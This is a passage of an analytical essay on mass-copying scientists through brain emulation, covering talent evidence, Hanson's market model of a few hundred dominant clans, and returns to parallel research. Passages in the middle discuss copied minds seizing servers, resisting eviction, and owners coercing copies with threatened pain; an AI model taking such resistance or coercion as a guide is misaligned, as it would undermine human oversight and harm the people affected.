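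Studies of institutions seem to disagree about how much a researcher's position matters. In *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists*, researchers at elite institutions had published 8.5% more papers than others by mid-career and received 62% more citations. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that matched pairs of mid-career researchers, one of whom moved to a place with more funded students and postdoctoral researchers and the other to a place with fewer. Differences in this labour supply, not in talent, largely explained why elite departments publish more. *Why so Few, Still?* reports a similar result for more than 2,400 early-career computer scientists, whose output depended more on where they found jobs than on where they had trained.

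Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, studied 11,535 academics who changed universities in the United States and reached almost the opposite conclusion. They projected each person's output from the years before the move and compared the projection with actual output afterwards. On average, publications stayed within about 5% of the projection, even when people moved to more prestigious universities. *Career on the Move* (2014) had also found no gain from moving to an elite institution, and a modest loss from moving to a lower-ranked one.

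These results are easier to reconcile if established researchers take much of their position with them when they move. A professor who changes universities keeps a reputation and a network of colleagues, and usually finds laboratories and students at the new one. Yan and Ni's result shows that it matters little which American research university employs an established scientist. But a newly started copy has no university at all, and the result doesn't tell us how well the same person would do without one.

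### Talent before the career begins

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, measures their ability before they have a laboratory or a reputation. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.3% more citations later in life. A participant who scored 11 points higher than another, a difference of one standard deviation, would have about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments.

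An earlier draft, Gaulé (2018), concluded that the link reflects talent and not the opportunities a medal might bring. But talent was far from sufficient. Participants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. Many of them never took a doctorate, so the gap includes people who left mathematics as well as those who stayed and had fewer opportunities.

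Evidence on patents also points to both causes. According to Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, Aghion and colleagues found that being in the top tenth for IQ raised a person's chance of becoming an inventor by two to three percentage points, when the average chance was 1%. In a study by Bell and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and Gaule, children from the richest 1% of American families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families below the median income.

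An Olympiad score would still be a poor way to choose one person to copy a million times. Only about one gold medallist in 56 goes on to win a major science prize, though that is some forty times the rate for undergraduates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Choosing by Olympiad score would also miss most of the best people. Olympiad participants won only 5% of the major prizes in the study, and most of those were in mathematics. Chemistry Olympiad participants won one, and biology Olympiad participants won none.

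The evidence makes an r of about a half reasonable, though not well established. Bertolotti and colleagues attribute 46% of the variation in output between researchers to differences in productivity, and most of the rest to differences in funding and time. The figure is 80% if they don't adjust for productive people tending to get more resources. They could not separate fixed ability from accumulated advantage, so part of the 46% may also be due to researchers' positions. In mathematics, which needs little equipment, r is probably higher than in laboratory science.

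### What a star gives to others

A researcher's own output doesn't include what colleagues gain from working with them. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measured this gain by comparing the coauthors of 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active with similar coauthors of stars who lived. Scientists choose their collaborators, so a star's colleagues may be productive because of the star or may have been productive already. Sudden deaths help separate these explanations because they remove the star for reasons unrelated to the colleagues' work.

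The bereaved coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The fall was no larger for coauthors of stars with good connections to the main funding agency, which suggests that lost patronage was not the cause. It was larger for coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas that nobody else could replace.

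This is some of the best evidence that part of a star's value is in the brain, where a scan would capture it. The stars had 47 coauthors each on average, so the total loss per star equalled the output of two to four coauthors. A first copy might restore that output, but the next thousand would add much less for the same colleagues because they would begin with the same ideas.

### Testing copies before choosing

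With copies, an operator can come close to rerunning a scientist's career to find out how much of it was luck. The operator starts twenty copies from one saved state, gives each a different problem, and compares their average result with that of another candidate's copies. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out across the problems. If every candidate's copies get the same equipment and assistants, differences in position disappear as well.

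Sinatra and colleagues could estimate Q with an error below 10% once a scientist had published 20 papers. A living physicist may need ten years or more to publish that many. Twenty copies working at human speed could produce 20 papers in the time it takes to write one. Counting citations would take another ten years, so the operator would need a quicker way to judge the work. The operator could set the copies problems that other researchers have solved since the scan, much as Owen and Bye tested AI models against unseen papers. This test would measure skill at solving problems better than skill at finding them.

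Suppose that ten scientists have records as good as the top person's in the worked example, with σ at 1 and r at 0.5. Copying one of them at random would give a q of 5.7. If tests revealed which of the ten had the most talent, copying that person instead would raise q to about 11. Testing ten candidates with twenty copies each takes 200 copies, which even the AI hardware of 2026 could run if the simplest brain models are sufficient. At $200,000 per copy per year, a year of testing would cost $40 million, while running a million copies of a less talented candidate for a year would cost $200 billion.

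Getting the candidates is the expensive part. Because scanning destroys the brain, the operator could test only people who had already died and been scanned. At first, most of the world's best scientists would be missing from that group. Later, employers would also compare originals by the wages their copies could earn.

### What a copy leaves behind

A scan of a chemist would not include the chemist's laboratory, so a million copied chemists would need a million places to work or would have to share. Mathematicians would lose much less by being copied without their workplaces. Bertolotti and colleagues found that output depends on funding most in chemistry and engineering and least in the social sciences.

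Copying only the best researchers also leaves out their students and assistants. Suppose a professor with nine assistants publishes ten times as much as a scientist who works alone. The group of ten then produces no more per person than the lone scientist. If the operator staffs such groups entirely with copies of the professor, nine in ten copies will do the assistants' work. They may do it very well, but we can't judge how well from the professor's publication record.

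Reputation also inflates a researcher's record. Scientists read and cite a famous author's work partly because of the name, and people with good ideas bring them to someone well known. Frota and colleagues found that researchers' productivity was more likely to have affected their number of collaborators than the reverse, which fits the view that successful people attract colleagues. A clan might inherit its original's fame, but its members would have to share the attention that the original had alone.

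A strong record can also come from being first. If one chemist publishes a discovery in March and a rival would have published it in June, the first chemist gets nearly all the credit, despite bringing the discovery forward by only three months. In a crowded field, a small advantage in speed can produce a very large advantage in citations. Copying the winner does not multiply this advantage, because the clan can make the discovery only once. Records are a better guide to the value of copying scientists who worked on problems that nobody else would have solved for decades.

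A field's output after its leader dies gives some idea of how replaceable leaders are. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that the dead star's collaborators publish less in the field, but other scientists publish more. In the working-paper version, which covers 452 life scientists, the increase averages 8.6%. These other scientists' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many of their authors were new to the field. Apparently the stars had been keeping some good researchers out. A clan of a leading scientist could keep such researchers out for much longer, and its members would all share the views that had put the newcomers off.

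## How a market would settle on a few hundred originals

If many companies could copy researchers and sell their work, competition rather than a single operator would determine who was copied a million times. Copies that earned more than their hardware cost would multiply, and the rest would disappear. Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that such a market would end with most emulations descended from very few people.

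### From one lawyer to most lawyers

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an investor offering to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living, and she may agree even if the copy has to start out in debt for its hardware. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers what they can charge, and she keeps agreeing until the wage reaches the least she would accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, a large share of them copies of her, and many of the others have lost their jobs. Most people might refuse to be copied on these terms, but the argument needs only a few to accept, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up.

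The wage can't stay below the cost of running a copy. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would be roughly

hardware rent + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete

The extra payoff matters because a second clan will pay for training only if it expects to recover the cost, and without a second clan the first could charge far more than its costs. Hanson (2016) estimates in *The Age of Em* that almost all wages would be within a factor of four of the hardware cost by the time operators had scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful adjustments to the models.

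Sharing the cost of training favours large clans. Suppose a copy costs $200,000 a year to run and training takes five years, for a total of $1 million. A clan of 100 has to recover $10,000 from each member, but a clan of 100,000 has to recover only $10.

Talent would also stop earning a premium. A brilliant lawyer is expensive today because there is only one of her, but anyone with hardware could run another copy of an emulated lawyer. According to a passage of the book quoted by Econlib, employers would therefore hire more lawyers relative to janitors. By the same reasoning, an emulated laboratory would employ few ordinary assistants, since a copy of a Nobel laureate would cost hardly any more.

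When wages are close to costs, even a small difference in productivity produces a large difference in market share, as Shulman explained in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, a 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. Suppose the hardware for one copy rents for $200,000 a year, and copies of most originals do work worth exactly that. If copies of one original do 5% more work, their operator can offer up to $210,000 for the same hardware. At that rent, each of the other copies loses $10,000 a year, and its operator shuts it down. A living lawyer who is 5% better than her rivals can't drive them out of the market this way, because she can serve only so many clients.

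### Alice and Bob

Shulman imagined millions of programmers running on Google's servers, all copies of one person called Alice and all expert in the same programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of Bob who have learned the new language do the same work for less. Google then has reason to evict the Alices, which means ending them when they can't pay for their hardware. The replacements could also be Alices. Teaching every copy would be wasteful, so an investor would pay for one Alice to learn the new language and then copy her, and those copies would displace the untrained Alices. Copies of one chemist would face the same threat if a new instrument replaced the technique they had trained in.

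The Alices would know what was coming, and Shulman doubted they would accept it quietly. They would be numerous and skilled, and they could easily find allies because most other emulations would have reason to fear the same fate. He concluded that the owners of capital would probably lose it unless they could reliably make emulations obey to the point of self-sacrifice. Hanson's peaceful market therefore depends on that level of control, which an owner could also use to take over the world with an obedient population.

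Hanson has suggested ways to reduce the conflict. In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012), he proposed retiring unwanted copies by running them very slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, a million retired Alices would need about as much hardware as a thousand working ones. In 1994 he argued that groups who live, work and trade with everyone else rarely revolt, and he warned against treating emulations as property. These measures would help only if the Alices trusted someone to keep paying for their retirement.

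### Where the figure of 300 comes from

In the 2012 talk, Hanson said that most emulations might come from "maybe 300 humans". He described the concentration with a power law, in which doubling a size threshold multiplies the number of groups above it by (½)^α, where the exponent α (alpha) is constant. Nautilus' *Investing Is More Luck Than Talent* explains the same rule for personal fortunes.

Whether most copies belong to large or small clans depends on whether α is below or above 1. Suppose we sort clans into size ranges, each starting at twice the size of the one before, so that clans in each range have twice as many members as those in the range below. If α is 1, each range has half as many clans as the one below it, so every range contains the same total number of copies. If α is 2, each range has only a quarter as many clans, and most copies belong to small clans. If α is 0.5, each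 range has 71% as many clans and therefore 1.4 times as many copies, so the largest clans contain most of the population.

Under the same rule, the kth largest clan has k^(−1/α) times as many members as the largest. If operators scanned a million people and the resulting clans followed the rule exactly, the copies would be distributed as follows.

| α | Share in the largest clan | Share in the 300 largest clans | Clans needed to reach half of all copies |
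|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05% | 1.7% | 250,000 |
| 1 | 7% | 44% | 750 |
| 0.9 | 13% | 63% | 55 |
| 0.8 | 22% | 81% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 99.8% | 1 |

In *The Future of Inequality*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson puts α at about 2 for families through most of history and about 1 for today's firms and cities. He expects it to be lower for clans because of evidence about consumer brands. A study of 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods estimated α separately for each type of product. Of the 48 types with a statistically significant estimate, 83% had an α below 1, so a few brands had most of the sales. Hanson expects a few clans to dominate each occupation in the same way. He also thinks people may prefer to deal with personalities they already know, which would favour a few hundred familiar clans over strangers. He still expects no clan to exceed about a third of the total.

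This reasoning supports concentration much better than it supports the number 300. In the table's model, the largest clan stays below a third of all copies if α is above about 0.7, but it takes 300 clans to reach half of all copies only if α is about 0.97. Nobody could predict α that precisely from food sales. The brand estimates also apply to one type of product at a time, so the total number of clans would depend on how many occupations there are and how many of them one clan can serve. A total of 300 could mean three clans in each of a hundred occupations or thirty in each of ten. The estimates also exclude brands with less than 1% of sales, so they don't show how many small clans would survive.

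By 2016 Hanson expected most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Both figures are best read as a judgement that the number of originals would be in the hundreds or low thousands, out of the billions of people who might have been copied.

### Would the winners be the most docile?

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan thinks a market would choose a different kind of person. In a review for Econlib (2016), he asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most robot-like people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In another Econlib post that year, he added that the whole analysis depends on which people operators copy, and that no standard academic theory predicts whom they would choose.

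Caplan (2016) later set out the argument in steps. Most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them, and their owners could choose whom to copy and how to treat the copies. The main selfish reason not to enslave a skilled worker is that the owner doesn't know how much the worker can do. An owner of emulations could find out by running a few dozen copies with life-or-death reasons to excel, then threaten every later copy with pain if it does worse. Docile people would be the most profitable to copy because, as he put it in Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, their owners need not spend resources frightening them into compliance. A population chosen for docility would also be unlikely to rebel.

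In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey objected that such tests reveal ability only when tasks are fairly uniform. He added that a human who checked a very fast emulation once a day would see it only once every three or four years of its working life. An owner could check copies that run at human speed far more often, but the objection about uniform tasks applies strongly to research. A mathematician who fails to prove a theorem in a year may have been idle, or the theorem may be false, and the owner couldn't tell which from other copies' results on other theorems.

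After reading the literature on slavery, Hanson wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he still could not find a reason to expect emulations to be so docile. He also argues in *The Age of Em* that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves, since a free emulation would work for little more than the cost of its hardware. However, his own 1994 account partly matches Caplan's. In it, investors look for the few capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values", because they would work for the least. The two economists therefore agree that owners would copy a small and unusual group, but disagree about how much ability owners would give up for obedience.

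Requiring obedience could make a clan less productive, because it leaves fewer people to choose from. With σ at 1 and r at 0.5, as in the earlier estimates of talent, copying the person with the best record among a million researchers gives a q of 9.5. If the owner considers only the most docile 1%, and docility is unrelated to talent, copying the best of the remaining 10,000 gives a q of 5.7. A clan that produced 40% less than its rivals could not survive in a market where a 5% advantage is decisive. Owners would insist on extreme docility only if they stood to lose even more from disobedience, as they might if the Alices seized the servers.

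### Skills, head starts and laws

Hanson believes that up to a thousand highly productive originals would supply all the variation an economy needs, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book. If there were 300 originals and one in ten was a researcher, copies of 30 people would do all the research. Those 30 would not know every specialty when scanned, but their copies could learn. From one saved state, an operator could train one copy as a crystallographer and another as a statistician. At $200,000 a year per copy, ten years of training in each of a thousand specialties would cost $2 billion, or 1% of the cost of running a million copies for a year.

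The training would still take ten years at human speed, so the market would at first favour people who already knew the work. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later ones to be of young people who can learn more. But training might not reproduce differences in how people think. In 1994 Hanson accepted that a lack of diversity could put a large clan at a disadvantage in creative trades, so research would probably support more clans per worker than contract law would.

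The winners might also be the first people scanned rather than the best. If scanning is expensive compared with copying, or if hardware is cheap enough to run the earliest emulations very fast, Hanson thought billions of copies of the "first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job. They would have more experience than later arrivals, and employers would already know their work. Some might be people whose bodies had been frozen after death, because permission to experiment on their brains could be easier to get. In *Corporate Uploads Take Over* (Hanson, 2000), he expected most early emulations to come from corporate projects, since few individuals could afford the process.

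A better newcomer could overcome this advantage quickly if anyone were free to scan one. If a 5% lead were worth $10,000 a year per copy, a clan of 100,000 would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, enough to repay a very expensive scan. The first clans would be safer if the process were secret or if there were few good candidates. Candidates seem likely to be scarce at first, since few leading scientists would volunteer for a destructive scan while healthy. Hanson argued that delaying emulation would make the inequality worse, because hardware would keep getting cheaper and the first clans could grow larger before anyone else entered.

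All of this assumes light regulation, which Hanson uses as a reference case because economists' predictions are most reliable there. Caplan objects in his review that even the most permissive countries regulate technologies that threaten established interests, and that zoning alone could slow an emulation economy. If the law limited each original to 1,000 copies, the 4.4 million emulations that today's hardware could run at break-even prices would have to come from at least 4,400 originals. A minimum wage would do less to spread work among originals, because employers who had to pay every copy the same would still choose the most productive. Hanson expected a ban in one country to move emulation to another, so he preferred taxing copies and compensating those who lost out. He wrote in 2016 that limiting copying worldwide would require strong surveillance.

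AI could reduce the number of clans further. Since capable AI systems will probably arrive before emulations, copied researchers would compete for hardware with those systems as well as with one another. Clans would survive only in work where an emulation earned more per chip than an AI system.

### Wages, discoveries and loyalty

A market rewards research somebody will pay for soon. A physicist whose best idea becomes useful forty years later would earn little in the meantime, however high her q. A population of researchers selected for their wages would include many drug chemists and chip designers and few pure theorists. Hanson expects the successful clans to be smart, conscientious and agreeable, traits that would suit them to working on problems other people had chosen.

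A research project with its own hardware could choose differently, because it would not have to sell its results to pay rent. In another of the 2008 posts, Shulman expected such a project to have a workforce of much higher average quality than a human one. It would choose people for their ability to make the discoveries it wanted, and it could put up with a difficult temperament. If it wanted a different approach to its problem, it could also run copies of someone a competitive market would evict, such as the tenth-best researcher in a specialty. With the same assumptions about talent as before, the tenth-best record among 10,000 researchers gives a q of 4.1, compared with 5.7 for the best, so those copies would produce about a quarter less.

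A state that wanted weapons or codebreaking would need researchers who were loyal as well as skilled. Hanson wrote in 2008 that projects seeking profit would choose sane people who could earn high wages, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He acknowledged that a ruler like Stalin might run a project differently. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* argues that competition itself would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, which would make loyalty an advantage.

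Selecting for loyalty would narrow the choice of scientists, just as selecting for docility would. If a state trusted only the most loyal hundred of 10,000 eligible scientists, the best of them would give a q of 2.8 instead of 5.7, assuming loyalty and talent are unrelated. Running twice as many copies would make up the difference in research input. The state might well accept running the extra copies, because a single disloyal copy with access to its own saved state could give a rival country the entire clan.

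## Diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel

Copying the right originals raises a field's research input, but the parallel exponent, λ, determines how much this speeds up the field. The same century of progress would take 24 years with a λ of 0.25 and four months with a λ of 1. Economists have tried to narrow this range of λ by using an equation called the idea production function to study how past research responded to extra effort.

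### The idea production function

The equation makes the growth of knowledge depend on how much research people are doing now and on how much they have already discovered. In symbols, leaving out a constant that depends on the units,

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of knowledge in a field, measured by something like the number of calculations a dollar buys. L is research input, which equals H + qN for a field with H average human researchers and N copies. The difficulty exponent, β, determines how much harder progress gets as A rises. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), the economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to model the productivity of a whole economy, and others have since applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine.

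One reason for λ to fall below 1 is that researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose 1,000 researchers each pick one of 1,000 equally promising problems at random. Together they will cover only about 630 of the problems. Ten times as many researchers would cover almost all of them, but that is only 1.6 times as many problems. A central office could prevent this duplication among the first 1,000 researchers by assigning the problems, but it would then run out of promising problems to assign. The other main reason is that some steps have to be done in order. A biologist can't test a compound until a chemist has made it, however many biologists are waiting.

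β describes something else, which is that people tend to make the easy discoveries first. If β is 0.5 and A rises fourfold, the same researchers will make A grow only half as fast as before. One person working alone for a thousand years would have this problem but would never duplicate a colleague's work. The loss from λ appears on the day the extra researchers arrive, whereas the loss from β builds up with each discovery, no matter how many people made it.

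### A hundred times the researchers

If research input rises a hundredfold, the pace at first rises by 100^λ.

| λ | Pace with 100 times the input | Progress per unit of input, compared with before | Input needed for 10 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 times | 6% | 316 times |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 25% | 27 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 100% | 10 times |

In a field of 10,000 people, it would take about 174,000 copies with a talent multiplier of 5.7 to raise research input a hundredfold.

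An operator who wanted as much progress as possible would spread these copies over several fields, because the first extra researchers in a field add the most. Suppose there are ten fields of equal size and λ is 0.7. If all the copies join one field, it moves 25 times as fast and the other nine continue at their old speed, so the average speed-up is 3.4 times. If the operator divides the copies equally, every field moves about 5.3 times as fast. A government that badly wanted a particular weapon might still concentrate its copies and accept the lower average.

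A speed-up of 25 produces a century of progress in four years only if the human workforce would otherwise have stayed the same size. If it would have grown by 4% a year, it would have been about 50 times as large by the end of the century, and people who had not yet joined would have made most of the century's progress. A workforce that jumps to 100 times its present size and stays there would need 21 years to make the same progress if λ is 0.7, 38 years if λ is 0.4, and 13 years if λ is 1. Proportionally, λ makes less difference to these times than it would if the human workforce stayed the same size. The value of β has no effect on them, because both workforces have to solve the same problems.

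### Estimates of λ and β

The simplest method that Erdil and colleagues describe is to divide the growth rate of a field's output (A) by the growth rate of its research input (L). Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used this method in 2020. If the technology improves by 14% a year and the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, the result is 1.4. This is an estimate of λ/β because, when A grows at a steady rate, L^λ rises as fast as A^β, and so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A.

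The ratio alone does not determine either exponent. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that Epoch AI estimated a ratio of 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. A ratio of 1.4 fits a λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.29, a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5, or a λ of 1 with a β of 0.71. All three pairs imply the same history during steady growth, but speed-ups of 6, 25 and 100 times when research input suddenly rises a hundredfold.

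An abrupt change in research input would make it possible to estimate the exponents separately. If a field's workforce doubled overnight, the pace of progress would immediately rise by a factor of 2^λ, before the problems had time to get harder. Research workforces rarely change this abruptly, so the first mass copying of researchers might also provide the first good measurement of λ. Analysts can use regression and more elaborate statistical methods to estimate the exponents from smaller changes in past research input, but progress is irregular too. The chess program Stockfish, for example, suddenly became much more efficient in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. An analyst estimating the effect of extra programmers has to decide how much of that jump to credit to them.

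Research input is also hard to count. An analyst explaining the progress of chess programs could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone working on any game-playing program, and in a young field the narrower group often grows far faster. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because they couldn't add up all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it. Erdil and colleagues report that in many cases no measure of input fits the data significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect. Such data can't distinguish a λ of 0.4 from one of 0.7, though this doesn't mean that research is useless.

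Studies that count patents often give low values of λ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists exponents on research input of 0.12 to 0.3 from Samuel Kortum's work on American patents, and of 0.2 to 0.85 from Michael Porter and Scott Stern's work on the developed countries of the OECD. With λ at 0.2, a hundredfold increase in research input would multiply the pace of progress by only 2.5. But patent counts also depend on patent law and companies' legal strategies, which can hide the effect of extra research and make λ look too low. In a 2020 review of many such estimates, Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input. Their earlier review found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of existing ideas.

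Estimates based on human researchers may also be too low for copies. When a profession grows, the newcomers may be less able than those already there, a problem that Erdil and colleagues say can remain even after economists adjust for wages. Suppose a field has ten times as many researchers as before but, allowing for their ability, only five times the research input, and it now progresses four times as fast. Counting heads gives a λ of 0.6, but the true value is 0.86. Copying doesn't lower average ability, because every copy is as able as the first.

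Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, needed values for a model of AI systems taking over AI research. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the central assumptions are a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.25. The model combines two inputs, researchers' thinking and computing power for experiments, and gives them equal weight, so that

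research input = (thinking)^0.5 × (experiments)^0.5

When computing power stays fixed, the exponent on the number of researchers is therefore 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Forethought allowed this combined exponent to vary between 0.15 and 0.6. With the weights held equal, this range would imply a λ between 0.3 and 1.2, but it is based more on judgement than on measurement. Forethought acknowledges that the best evidence is about the ratio, not its separate parts.

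In the model, adding researchers speeds up software progress less than making them think faster. Having thirty times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while leaving their number unchanged and having them think thirty times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast.

No single value of λ has strong support. A reasonable working range is 0.4 to 0.7, which allows for the patent studies being biased downwards and for copies not diluting talent, but 0.2 remains possible.

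### Steps that have to come in order

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg argued that 10,000 people researching for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people researching the same thing for ten. This is true for any λ below 1. In one year, the larger group would do five years of the smaller group's work if λ is 0.7, but only two and a half years of it if λ is 0.4. Sandberg's reasons suggest a stricter limit, because some insights are rare and don't come sooner when more people look for them, and researchers often have to wait for one experiment to finish before they can design the next. If a discovery depends on forty such steps in a row and each takes at least three months, it will take at least ten years, however many researchers work on it.

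Extra researchers can sometimes get round this by preparing for every outcome. Suppose each step has two possible results, and each result calls for a different next step. With 1,023 teams, an operator could start every step that might be needed over the next ten stages at once, then keep the work that matched the actual results. Ten stages would take as long as one, so about a thousand times the researchers would produce a tenfold speed-up, equivalent to a λ of one third. Covering twenty stages this way would take about a million teams. The method fails if nobody can list the possible results in advance, or if a step needs material produced by the previous one.

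Sandberg's evidence came from AI. Between 1970 and 2010, computing power grew a billionfold and the number of people in computer science grew twentyfold, but machine intelligence did not improve as radically. The hardware part of this evidence is now much weaker, because AI has improved enormously since 2010 and Forethought attributes about half of AI's recent progress to additional computing. The twentyfold increase in people may still have increased the pace of progress by much less than twentyfold.

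Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thought that science in general benefits much more from extra time than from extra people. He judged that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the later period had many more scientists. One of his examples was a 1999 chess match between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a team of internet users. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young stars and a master advised them. The team played far better than its strongest members would have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

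The match is weak evidence about copied researchers. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions during the game, which gave him a large advantage. Few of the voters were masters, and they could pass skill to one another only by talking. A team of 5,000 Kasparovs would have had no weaker players to teach, but its members would still have had to communicate in words.

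Yudkowsky also considered several explanations for why more scientists have not brought faster progress, and they have different implications for copying. One, which matches the graphene experimenter's account, is that problems get harder about as fast as fields add scientists. In that case β explains the lack of a speedup, and λ could still be high. Yudkowsky doubted this explanation because he couldn't see how funders would coordinate such a balance. But Jones's equation produces the balance without coordination when the number of researchers grows steadily. If progress runs too fast, problems get harder more quickly and progress slows. If it runs too slowly, difficulty rises less quickly and the growing workforce catches up.

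Another possibility is that science depends on long chains of discoveries, so much of the money spent on additional scientists achieves little. If so, the low returns are due to λ, and a clan would do no better than the same number of living scientists of equal ability.

Yudkowsky mostly blamed human institutions and habits. New theories may have to wait for the defenders of the old ones to retire. An organisation may also have room for only a few "heroes", while everyone else senses that the important roles are taken. This could explain why a ten-person company often seems about as inventive as a ten-thousand-person one, though Yudkowsky admitted that the mechanism was not overwhelmingly plausible. He also suspected that universities can turn out people with doctorates but don't know how to produce real scientists, who learn their craft from a few experienced mentors.

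He expected an AI designed from scratch to escape most of these problems, but emulations would escape only some. Copying would perfectly reproduce a scientist's unwritten skills, without years of schooling. But the copies would also have the original's ambition and stubbornness, and they might never retire. If the hero theory is right, most of the 174,000 copies would feel they had no room to do anything important.

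### The limit from experiments

Many projects include waiting that no number of researchers can shorten, for example while cells grow or patients complete a course of treatment. Let f be the fraction of a project's time that goes on such waiting. If a larger workforce does everything else s times as fast, the project takes f + (1 − f)/s of its former time, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s)

The speed-up stays below 1/f, however large s becomes. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law, and it gives the limit on how much a program can gain from extra processors. The three values of s from a hundredfold increase in researchers give the following speed-ups.

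| Share of time that can't be shortened (f) | λ = 0.4 (s = 6) | λ = 0.7 (s = 25) | λ = 1 (s = 100) | Upper limit (1/f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 5 | 11 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |

In a field where f is 20%, raising λ to its best possible value increases the speed-up only from 3.1 to 4.8. Reducing f to 5% would help more than any improvement in how the copies divided their work, unless λ was very low.

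The formula treats f as fixed, but better thinking can reduce the amount of experimentation a discovery needs. Suppose a drug laboratory can test 100 compounds a year and one of them works. If thousands of copied chemists studied the candidates beforehand and raised the success rate to 10%, the same laboratory would find ten working drugs a year. It could never find more than 100, but that limit is far above its present output. Choosing which compounds to test therefore becomes a large part of the work. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) makes this point about AI systems, which can produce far more hypotheses than any laboratory could test. It proposes ranking hypotheses by plausibility, cost and how much each result would reduce uncertainty.

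Forethought expects similar savings in AI research, where experiments use computing power instead of chemicals. Researchers with more time to think could find mistakes before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and learn from small models how large ones would behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. In interviews that Forethought cites, AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by only 40%.

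Even so, researchers expect a shortage of experiments to cancel most of the benefit of extra thinking. Forethought describes a survey that asked five AI researchers what would happen if each human in their field were replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems thinking 30 times as fast. This would increase thinking 900-fold while computing power stayed the same. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Five people's guesses about an unfamiliar situation are weak evidence, but they are much closer to the lower rows of the table than to a speed-up of 900.

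### More ideas than tests

Laboratories are already running into this limit because AI has sped up some kinds of thinking. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved within the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

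Saving seven hours of a 40-hour week lets one person do the work of about 1.2, which is a small gain compared with a hundredfold increase in researchers. If a gain of this size is enough to lengthen the queue for experiments, a clan of copied chemists would have to wait for experiments almost immediately. However, AI can also suggest hypotheses directly, so the number of hypotheses has probably risen by more than the time savings alone would imply.

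The survey is an imperfect test of the experiment limit. A growing backlog shows that scientists are producing hypotheses faster than they can test them, but it doesn't measure f or show how many discoveries they make. The scientists came from online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. AI also helps with some tasks more than others. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery was still held back by tasks that AI "may not yet be very good at". A copied scientist could do more of those tasks, including deciding what to do when an experiment fails.

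Checking takes time as well. Hall reports that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats such validation as the most urgent question that AI-generated ideas raise for science funders. Colleagues might trust a copy of a respected chemist more than they trust a language model, but they would still need to test the copy's predictions in a laboratory.

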